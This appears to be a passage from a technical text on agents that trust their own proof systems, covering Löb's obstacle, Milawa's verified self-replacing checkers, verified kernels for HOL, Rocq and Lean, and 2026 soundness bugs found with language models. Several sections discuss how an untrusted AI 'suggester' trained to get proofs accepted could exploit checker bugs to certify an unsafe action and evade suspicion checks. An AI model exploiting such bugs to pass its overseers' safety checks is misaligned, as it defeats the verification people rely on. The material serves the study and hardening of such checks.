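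The agent also needs a new rule for acting. Suppose it can prove both Safe(open) and ¬Safe(open). If it still acts on any proof of safety, it will open the valve. If it acts only when Safe(open) has a proof and ¬Safe(open) has none, it has to establish that a proof doesn't exist, which a search cannot do. In practice it could search for a proof of ¬Safe(open) for a fixed time and use its default action if it finds one. The detector also has to look for any statement that the agent has proved along with its negation, since 0 = 1 no longer follows from every contradiction.

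A paraconsistent logic does not make self-trust safe, because the proof of Löb's theorem never derives a conclusion from a contradiction. If the logic's "if ..., then" allows the steps in that proof, and the designers add "if □φ, then φ" for every φ, the agent can again prove every statement, including that every action is safe.

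## Proving that a changed proof checker adds no new theorems

An agent that uses T cannot prove Con(T) unless T is inconsistent. But it can often prove the weaker claim that a change to its proof system introduces no contradiction unless there was one already. The theorem prover Milawa relies on such proofs to replace its own proof checker ten times.

### Conservative extensions and relative consistency

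Suppose the designers of the valve agent want to write Low(t) instead of "the pressure at minute t is below 5 bar". They extend T to W by adding the symbol Low and an axiom that defines Low(t) as the longer statement. We can turn any proof in W into a proof in T by writing out every Low(t) in full. The new axiom then becomes "the pressure at minute t is below 5 bar if and only if the pressure at minute t is below 5 bar", which T proves. So W proves no statement in T's language that T does not already prove. Logicians call W a conservative extension of T.

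A relative consistency proof shows that W is consistent if T is. This holds whenever W is a conservative extension of T, because 0 = 1 is a statement in T's language, but it can also hold when W is not conservative. For example, the translation into constructible sets described earlier shows that ZFC is consistent if ZF is, but ZFC proves statements about sets that ZF does not.

Relative consistency alone is a weak requirement for an agent. Let U be the theory PA + not-Con(PA). PA can prove that if PA is consistent, so is U. An agent that accepted every theory it could prove consistent relative to its own might therefore move from PA to U and start proving false claims about which programs halt. Requiring that a change add no new theorems is safer.

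A definition can make a theory inconsistent if no function satisfies it. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, give the example f(x) = 1 + f(x), which implies f(0) = 1 + f(0), but no number is one more than itself. Milawa therefore accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the function always terminates. To prove this, the user names a quantity, such as the length of a list, and shows that it gets smaller with every recursive call.

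### How Milawa replaces its own checker

Jared Davis built Milawa as a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin. Milawa's theorems are about functions on whole numbers, symbols and ordered pairs. Most of these functions are also Lisp programs, so Milawa can prove theorems about a proof checker and then run it.

The first checker, A, has about 100 functions and 800 lines of code, according to Myreen and Davis (2011), in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover*. It accepts only proofs in which every step uses a primitive rule, which makes the proofs very long. For example, A has no rule that leads from "P or Q" to "Q or P", so a proof needs three lines:

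1. P or Q. (given)
2. Not-P, or P. (primitive rule)
3. Q or P. (lines 1 and 2, by the rule that leads from "P or Q" and "not-P, or R" to "Q or R")

The second checker, B, accepts the swap as a single step, along with 25 other new rules. Before Milawa will use B, it requires a proof of what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim:

*For every x, if B accepts x as a proof, then there is a p that A accepts as a proof of the same formula.*

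One proves this by writing, for each new rule, a small program that produces the longer proof, like the three lines above. Davis proves that each program's output has the form of a proof, that it ends in the right formula and that A accepts it. Applying these programs throughout a proof in B gives a proof in A. The claim doesn't require B to accept everything that A accepts, so it would hold even for a useless checker that rejected every proof.

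Once A has accepted a proof of the fidelity claim, the command "switch" replaces A with B. B then checks the fidelity claim for the third checker, and so on up to the eleventh, which can apply whole sequences of proof-search methods as one step. In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009), slides from his thesis defence, Davis explains that Milawa itself finds the proofs of its soundness but a simple program checks them. This avoids relying on a prover's bare assertion, "I never lie". The full prover has the same role as the valve agent's suggester, so a fault in it could waste time but could not make the checker accept a bad proof.

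The intermediate checkers keep the proofs small enough to construct. The proof that B is faithful already takes up 1.7 GB, and a direct proof for the final checker would be far too large to construct in A or B. To show how much each level reduces proof size, Davis and Myreen wrote out the proof of one moderately difficult lemma for different checkers. Sizes are in millions of ordered pairs, the units from which Milawa builds its proofs.

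| Checker | Time to build proof (seconds) | Size (millions) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | failed with over 25 GB of memory allocated | – | – |
| 2 (B) | 6,238 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | 2,879 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 7 | 768 | 222 | 1,874 |
| 11 | 8 | 27 | 163 |

The second checker takes almost nine hours for this lemma, and the eleventh takes less than three minutes. The whole series of replacements involves 13,563 theorems and 8.4 GB of proofs. In 2009 Davis checked everything on three machines, which took between 13.8 and 31.2 hours.

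### Why the Löbian obstacle does not arise

The valve agent got stuck when it had to infer Safe(a) from □Safe(a). Milawa never makes this kind of inference. The fidelity claim is that if B has a proof of φ, then A has one too. Both parts of the claim are about proofs, so A can establish it by describing how to rewrite B's proofs as its own, without settling whether φ is true. When φ is 0 = 1, the claim is that B accepts a contradiction only if A does, so proving it also proves that B is consistent relative to A.

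Every new checker is also compared directly with A, regardless of which checker is in use at the time. The trust required therefore doesn't grow along the chain, and the theory doesn't get weaker with each step, unlike the theory of the agent that descended from T₇ to ZFC.

People must make the step from "A has a proof of φ" to φ themselves. Davis's project page, *Milawa*, describes A as short enough for mathematicians to verify by reading it. The designer also decided that a proof of fidelity is enough to justify a switch, and built this rule into the program.

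The valve agent's designers could likewise allow it to install a new checker whenever T proves that the new checker accepts only theorems of T, without asking for a proof that the installation is safe. This would solve the earlier problem with the faster checker, because each of its extra actions would still have a proof of safety in T, as long as T is Σ1-sound. But the rule covers only checkers, so it would not let the agent add Con(T) to its axioms or build a successor that decides how to act in a new way.

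### Where the chain depends on the first checker

Suppose B accepts some string as a proof of φ. A can confirm this by a finite calculation, so by the fidelity claim A proves the sentence "φ has a proof in A". That sentence is Σ1, so we can rely on it only if A is Σ1-sound.

In an extreme case, the first checker of a system like Milawa might use the theory U. Since U proves its own inconsistency, it proves the fidelity claim for every checker, including one that accepts all strings. The system could switch to that checker and then accept 0 = 1, even though U is consistent.

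The designers could guard against this by requiring an explicit translation. The claim would name a program that turns each proof in B into a proof in A, instead of saying "there is a p". If the program uses only loops whose length is fixed before they start, it always halts, and the claim becomes a Π1 sentence. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentences, so consistency would guarantee that any such claim it proves is true. Davis's proofs construct the translated proofs, but the claim that Milawa's kernel checks states only that they exist.

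If A is inconsistent, it proves the fidelity claim for every checker. Even then, a changed checker adds no new theorems, because A already accepts a proof of every formula.

### An outside proof, down to the machine code

The fidelity claim is about B as a mathematical function, but the computer runs B as a program. If the two differed, a proof about the function would not establish what the program accepts. Milawa's kernel reduces this risk by creating the program itself when the user defines the function and by preventing later redefinitions. But the kernel or the software that runs it could have a bug.

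Davis and Myreen addressed this with HOL4, a separate proof assistant that uses a stronger logic, higher-order logic (HOL). They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp implement this logic, and that the runtime executes Lisp programs correctly. The first result also covers the gap described above, because a sound logic is Σ1-sound. Therefore, if Milawa proves the fidelity claim for a checker, that checker is faithful to A.

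The runtime was the hardest part to trust. Ordinary Lisp systems have 15 to 50 MB of source code, far too much to verify. Myreen had already verified a Lisp interpreter, but it was too slow and could not handle enough memory for Milawa's proofs, so he built a new runtime, Jitawa, which compiles Lisp to machine code as it runs. The verified part of Jitawa is about 8,200 lines of machine code.

The combined theorem states that, for any input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints as theorems only formulas that are true in the intended interpretation. A program that always stopped with an error would satisfy this too, so Davis and Myreen ran the complete series of checker replacements on Jitawa. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on a standard Lisp system, and finished without an error.

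The theorem still depends on several things that the proof takes for granted:

- HOL4 did not accept a false proof. This involves its logic, its own code, the software that runs it and the computer on which Davis and Myreen used it.
- Their model of the processor is accurate. It covers only a subset of 64-bit x86 instructions, and they tested it less thoroughly than the 32-bit version it came from.
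- The operating system protects Milawa's memory from other programs, and the small unverified C program that starts Jitawa and handles input and output works.
- The definitions in HOL4, such as the definition of a true Milawa formula, express what they are supposed to express.

Someone who doubts the axioms of Milawa's logic gains little from this theorem, since HOL assumes more than Milawa does. The theorem is much better evidence that the program is correct. A reader can easily overlook a mistake in thousands of lines of code, and the proof uncovered two minor bugs that careful readers had missed. An agent that is confident in its theory but not in its checker would benefit from this kind of proof. Davis and Myreen estimate that Milawa and Jitawa took around four person-years in total.

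### Verified checkers for HOL, Rocq and Lean

HOL4 could prove Milawa's logic consistent because HOL4's own logic, HOL, is stronger. HOL cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Davis and Myreen describe two ways John Harrison found to come close. Ordinary HOL can prove the consistency of HOL with one axiom removed, and HOL with an extra axiom can prove the consistency of ordinary HOL. Harrison applied this to a model of the 400-line kernel of HOL Light, another prover for the same logic, but left out the kernel's mechanism for definitions. Ramana Kumar and colleagues later added definitions.

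Their work led to Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* reports a theorem, proved in HOL4, that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar) describes how the system runs a verified compiler inside its command loop and reads the same programming syntax as HOL Light, so users can work much as they do in HOL Light. This answers a doubt raised by Davis and Myreen, who in 2015 expected mainstream provers to be considerably harder to verify than Milawa.

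There are results about both the theory and the checker of Rocq, which was called Coq until recently. Bruno Barras interpreted a reduced version of the theory in set theory and formalized the soundness proof in Coq, as Myreen and Davis report in a shorter paper, also called *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues published a checker for most of Coq's kernel, with a proof in Coq that it follows the rules of the theory. Such a checker has to evaluate expressions to compare them, so it relies on evaluation always ending. Coq cannot prove this property, because it implies that the theory is consistent, so Sozeau and his colleagues had to assume it.

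Lean has a second checker, lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself and described in 2024. It was fast enough to check all of Lean's main mathematical library. Carneiro had begun but not finished proving that it implements Lean's theory correctly. The case for the theory's consistency rests on a separate argument, in which he interpreted an earlier version of the theory in ZFC with additional large infinite sets.

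| Checker | Where the proof is done | Assumption that replaces a consistency proof | Not covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | HOL4 | HOL is sound | HOL4, the hardware, input and output |
| Candle | HOL4 | a large enough universe of sets exists | HOL4, the hardware, input and output |
| Coq checker (2020) | Coq | evaluation always ends | modules and some features of the type system |
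| lean4lean (2024) | Lean | ZFC with strongly inaccessible cardinals is consistent | much of the link between program and theory |

Work on the Rocq and Lean checkers has continued since these publications, so the gaps in the last column may now be smaller. The assumptions in the third column will remain in some form, because removing them all would contradict Gödel's theorem.

### Reflection in a working prover

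Milawa's method cannot give an agent the step from □φ to φ. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented this step in HOL4, at the price of a stronger assumption. They distinguish outer HOL, in which the user works, from inner HOL, which is a formal description of HOL inside outer HOL. Their principle states that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ holds in outer HOL. The argument has three parts:

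1. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in every model of inner HOL. (This is the soundness theorem by Kumar and colleagues.)
2. Given a sufficiently large infinite set, outer HOL can construct one particular model, which contains copies of the numbers, functions and other objects of outer HOL.
3. In this model φ has the same meaning as in outer HOL. So if φ is true in the model, it is true outside.

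Most of the work is in the third part. Their program goes through the expressions in a given statement, starting with the smallest, and proves that each expression's value in the model is the copy of its value outside the model. For instance, it proves that "the successor of x" in the model is the copy of the real successor of x. Not everything can be copied, because the universe of sets that holds the copies cannot contain a copy of itself.

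Löb's theorem is no obstacle because the two theories differ. Outer HOL assumes the large infinite set and inner HOL does not, so an agent that reasons in outer HOL can trust a successor that reasons in inner HOL. The successor can't use the same assumption to trust a successor of its own. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore extended their method to cover model polymorphism, a technique for self-replacing systems in the same family as the parametric polymorphism described earlier. Model polymorphism assumes an infinite hierarchy of large sets, so the agent can use reflection repeatedly.

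The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains that the project was meant to show where the engineering difficulties lie, since theory alone could mislead. The most important difficulty came from a feature of HOL that the theoretical work had not highlighted. A single definition in HOL can apply to many types of object, such as lists of numbers and lists of functions, and the model has to keep the copies for different types separate. The next goal was to build toy agents in HOL that reason with model polymorphism.

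The method supports new definitions but not new axioms, because a new axiom might not be true. This would seriously restrict the valve agent, which adds an axiom with every sensor reading. The agent could use reflection for mathematics and for reasoning about code, but it would have to include its observations as assumptions in the statements it proves, as in "if these readings are correct, then opening the valve is safe".

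## How contradictions have been found in practice

Logicians have seriously proposed several theories that turned out to be inconsistent, but this is rare. Faults in proof checkers are much more common, and people working with AI systems found them at an unusual rate in 2026.

### Theories that turned out to be inconsistent

| Theory | Proposed | Refuted | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottlob Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* | 1893 | 1902, by Bertrand Russell | Russell's paradox |
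| Alonzo Church's first logic | 1932 | 1935, by Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser | a form of Richard's paradox |
| W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | 1942, by Rosser | the Burali-Forti paradox |
| ZFC with a Reinhardt cardinal | 1967 | 1971, by Kenneth Kunen | a theorem of infinite combinatorics |
| Per Martin-Löf's first type theory | 1971 | 1972, by Jean-Yves Girard | Girard's paradox, a relative of Burali-Forti |

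One of Frege's axioms implies that every condition determines a class, which contains exactly the things that meet the condition. Russell took the condition "x is not a member of itself". The class it determines is a member of itself exactly when it is not.

Church's logic was expressive enough to list all the functions on whole numbers that it could define. It could also define the function whose value at n is one more than the value of the n-th listed function at n. That function must therefore be in the list, say at position k, so its value at k is one more than its value at k, which is a contradiction.

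The Burali-Forti paradox is about ordinals, which measure the length of well-ordered series. The ordinals themselves form such a series, so some ordinal measures its length, and that ordinal would have to be larger than every ordinal, including itself. Quine restricted which classes could be members of other classes to block such arguments, but Rosser showed that the restriction was too weak. Martin-Löf's theory had a type of all types, which contained itself, and Girard used this to reconstruct a version of the paradox.

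William Reinhardt's axiom states that there is a map from the universe of sets into itself that preserves all truths about sets but moves some sets. Kunen derived a contradiction from it in ZFC. His proof needs the axiom of choice, and set theorists still study Reinhardt's axiom in ZF, which lacks choice.

Rosser and Girard each adapted a known paradox to a new theory. An agent deciding whether to adopt a theory could have its suggester try the known paradoxes first. This would guide the search with little computation, but it would have missed Russell's paradox, which was new, and Kunen's argument, which has little in common with the others.

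Church wrote to Gödel in 1932 that the only evidence for the consistency of *Principia Mathematica*, the standard system of the day, was that people had used it for some time without finding a contradiction. He thought that deriving many consequences from his own postulates would provide the same kind of evidence. His doctoral student Kleene then derived a good deal of arithmetic in Church's system, and Kleene and Rosser built on that work to find a contradiction. Ordinary use did therefore test the system, but only because two capable people were also looking for a contradiction.

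An agent could have done correct arithmetic with Frege's axioms for years, even though one of them was faulty. Frege's only unavoidable use of that axiom was to derive a principle about when two collections have the same number of members. That principle is enough for arithmetic, and it is consistent if standard theories are.

Martin-Löf's paper contained a proof that every computation in his theory ends, which would imply that the theory is consistent. The proof relied on informal principles as strong as those of the theory, so it had the same weakness as a theory's proof of its own consistency.

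Someone found a contradiction in each of the five theories within ten years. This is mildly encouraging for PA and ZFC, which mathematicians have used heavily for about a century without finding one. But the table can only contain theories whose contradictions somebody found, so it would omit a theory whose shortest contradiction is too long for anyone to write down.

### A false alarm about arithmetic

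On 26 September 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, claimed to have proved that PA is inconsistent. He had long doubted the principle of induction. His argument relied partly on a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which limits what a theory can prove about the complexity of particular strings. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error in his use of the theorem, and Nelson withdrew the claim on 1 October.

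Nelson had outlined why a contradiction must exist but had not written one out. The detector cannot raise this kind of false alarm, because it stops only at a complete proof. The valve agent would still be wrong to ignore such an outline entirely. If the outline seems plausible, the agent can use it to guide the search while it keeps working, or fall back on its default action if a mistake would be very harmful.

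### How often proof checkers fail

Rocq and Lean have a statement called False, which plays the role that 0 = 1 has played so far.

Sozeau (2021), in *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, writes that people report accepted proofs of False in Coq (now Rocq) at least once a year. He attributes these to programming errors and to unforeseen interactions between parts of the system. The kernel had grown to about 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 lines of C, compared with 400 lines for HOL Light's. In the theory itself, Sozeau knows of no inconsistency among the rules that Coq's developers had implemented over 30 years, except where a new axiom broke an unstated assumption. Univalence, an axiom about when two types are equal, conflicted in this way with the check that recursive definitions terminate.

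*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) gives a similar rate, an average of one critical bug a year, and identifies two checks as frequent sources of trouble. One is the termination check, which excludes definitions like f(x) = 1 + f(x). The other keeps types in an infinite series of levels so that no type contains itself, which is how later type theories avoid Girard's paradox. Both checks block known contradictions, and a bug in either can make one provable again.

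Coq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs since version 8.0, some of them still unfixed. Isabelle, another widely used proof assistant, has also had soundness bugs. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that its check for circular definitions missed cycles that passed through a type definition. They then proved that a corrected set of rules was consistent. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Machine Logic, Isabelle's creator Lawrence Paulson acknowledges that someone may discover "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow.

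According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. Its developers had kept the kernel simple, partly because of periodic reports of soundness bugs in Coq. For Lean 4, they added features to make the kernel faster, including built-in arithmetic for large numbers, direct support for nested inductive types (a more complex kind of type definition) and a built-in way to extract a component from a structure. These changes introduced some soundness bugs.

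How worrying a bug a year is depends on who or what writes the proofs. The CompCert paper argues that the compiler's designers would not exploit a Coq bug on purpose, and that they are highly unlikely to do so by accident in a way that escapes both inspection and testing. This is convincing for a small group of people who want their compiler to work, but much less so for the valve agent, whose suggester can be any program. If the agent's designers trained the suggester to get its proofs accepted, training would favour any proof that gets accepted, including one that depends on a bug.

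### Searching for faults with a language model

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin tested how easily a language model could find such bugs. He had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False, with hints from experts and about 72 hours of compute. It found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and three in unofficial Lean checkers.

At the historical rate, finding seven proofs of False in Rocq would take several years. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's ability, since it had expert help and the developers' list of past bugs shows where to look. Even so, the experiment suggests that the old rate reflected how hard people had been looking more than how many bugs there were.

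Some Rocq faults now have entries in public databases of security vulnerabilities. VulnCheck credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding one in which the termination check misses some recursive calls, which version 9.2.0 fixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* describes a second fault in the same check, which affects versions up to and including 9.2.0. Both have a severity of 6.8 out of 10. Red Hat (2026) adds that if a proof of False exploits the first fault, Rocq reports no unproved assumptions when users ask what the proof depends on. An agent that records the axioms behind each proof would therefore not detect the fault from that record.

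### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, dated 22 July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel was missing a check on the contents of certain definitions. Only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for people who receive proofs from untrusted sources.

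For the valve agent, this means the suggester must run in a separate process from the verifier. Treating the suggester as untrusted gives little protection if it shares memory with the proof checker, however good the checker's rules are.

A more serious case appeared three days later, on 25 July. Ramana Kumar, whose work on HOL the previous section described, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. This conjecture, which is still open, states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

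According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in the official kernel and one in nanoda. The official kernel failed to check one part of some nested type definitions. Nanoda does check that part, but it was missing a different check. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two bugs were found so close together because models had become strong enough to find them.

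Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. The reduction was useful because a proof of False shows for certain that something is broken, while a refuted conjecture could in principle be a real result. An agent could automate part of this work by deleting pieces of a suspicious proof as long as its checker still accepts the rest.

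According to the Lean 4.32.2 release notes, this bug also affects comparator. The fault is in Lean's implementation and not in its theory, according to the postmortem.

### More bugs in August and September

The Collatz case led the developers to review the kernel more carefully. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code. They label five as fixes for soundness problems, including the two from July, and two of the five affected comparator.

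Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, found with the company's internal models. The Lean notes for version 4.33.1 (21 August) describe the fixes. That makes eight soundness bugs in Lean within about a month, though several matter only if a hostile program runs alongside the kernel. The Lean notes for version 4.34.0 (14 September) state that all three of Selsam's need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source. All the proofs the valve agent receives come from untrusted sources.

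The kernel probably did not become so much worse in a few weeks. If most of the faults were already there in March, Stérin's search missed them, although it was much more productive than years of ordinary use had been for Rocq. A stronger model or a longer search might have found them then.

The developers have also added checks that should make unknown faults harder to exploit. The kernel now verifies some of the rules it generates itself, which it previously accepted without checking. By default, it also does not compute with numbers larger than 128 MB, which keeps it within the range where its arithmetic library has been used most. Older versions of that library had bugs that could make Lean accept false results.

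A fault outside the kernel can also let a bogus proof through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a very short proof of the theorem. The security company found the problem while trying out a way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6. The fault is in a function that extracts pieces of text, and the notes for version 4.34.0 list a fix for a mismatch between the function's mathematical definition and its compiled code. Davis and Myreen had worried about this sort of gap when they verified Milawa down to the machine code.

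### Whether independent checkers catch every bug

In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, claimed that independent kernels had caught every soundness bug in Lean's official kernel. A Lean presentation from June names three independent kernels (nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn). According to the presentation, disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The following table shows how well this safeguard worked for the Collatz bug and Selsam's three bugs.

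| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | How it came to light | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested type definition | AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture | nanoda has no such bug, but an older version accepted the proof through another one; lean4lean had the same bug |
| Stored answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | search with OpenAI's models | nanoda rejects the false proofs |
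| Missing check on whether something is a proposition | search with OpenAI's models | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably does not have the bug |
| Memory corruption in the software that runs Lean programs | search with OpenAI's models | no effect on checkers that do not use this software |

De Moura's claim no longer holds, because nanoda accepted the false proof in the third row without the help of a second, unrelated bug. One could still defend the claim in the Collatz case, since nanoda does not share the official kernel's bug and its current version rejects the proof.

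The table also shows how checkers that look independent can fail together. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had based its treatment of type definitions on the official kernel's. It is also written in Lean, so it runs on the same software as the official kernel and does not protect against the memory fault. Nanoda shares no code or runtime with the official kernel, but it had the same gap in its test for propositions. Two programmers implementing the same complicated theory can overlook the same case.

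Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect better against accidental mistakes than against deliberate search. If each checker wrongly accepts one in a million of the mistaken proofs that people write by accident, only about one in a trillion gets past both. That figure doesn't apply to a program that searches for a proof both will accept, because the program needs to find only one, and the Collatz proof was one.

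A second checker is still a good safeguard. An attacker must find two bugs, or one that both programs share, and a second checker rejected several of the false proofs from 2026. Lean's Kernel Arena encourages people to write more checkers by running each one on a collection of valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept and only later by speed. These tests should prevent old mistakes from returning, but they cannot cover kinds of mistake nobody has thought of yet.

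### Which of these checks an agent could run on itself

People noticed the Collatz bug because it led to a short refutation of the conjecture, which they knew was unlikely. An agent could keep a list of statements that should make it suspicious if it proves them, such as famous open problems and Con(T). It would also need to check proof length, since Fermat's Last Theorem is true and only its proof in the Trail of Bits example was absurd. This check takes almost no compute, but a suggester can easily evade it by exploiting a bug only to prove Safe(open), which leaves nothing absurd in the log.

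Trying to prove a checker correct can also reveal a bug, as Carneiro's work on lean4lean did in Lean's official kernel. The agent could try to prove in T that its checker accepts only what the rules of T allow. The step where the proof fails is a good place to look for a bug. This works less well for the axioms, as Martin-Löf's own consistency proof shows.

The agent could run a second checker on every proof before it acts. Carneiro measured lean4lean as 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, so running both would take a bit more than twice as long as running the kernel alone. A second checker helps only against faults in a checker, not against bad axioms. The designers should choose checkers written by different people, in different languages, with different arithmetic libraries. They also need a way to update both checkers, since the Collatz proof got past nanoda only because that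 version was out of date. But each update changes the agent's proof system, so it needs approval like any other change.

Deliberate search found most of the faults from 2026, and an agent can run such a search too. It would give a capable model the agent's axioms and checker and ask for a proof of 0 = 1. The search can expose both bad axioms and bugs, as long as it uses the checker the agent actually relies on. The searcher should be a separate program from the suggester, because a suggester that gains from a bug may not report it. If the search finds nothing, the agent learns about as much as Stérin did about Lean's kernel in March.

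After any repair to the checker, the agent should recheck its old proofs, so it must keep the complete proofs and not just a list of theorems. If the repaired checker rejects a proof, the agent has to review whatever depended on it, as it does after giving up an axiom.
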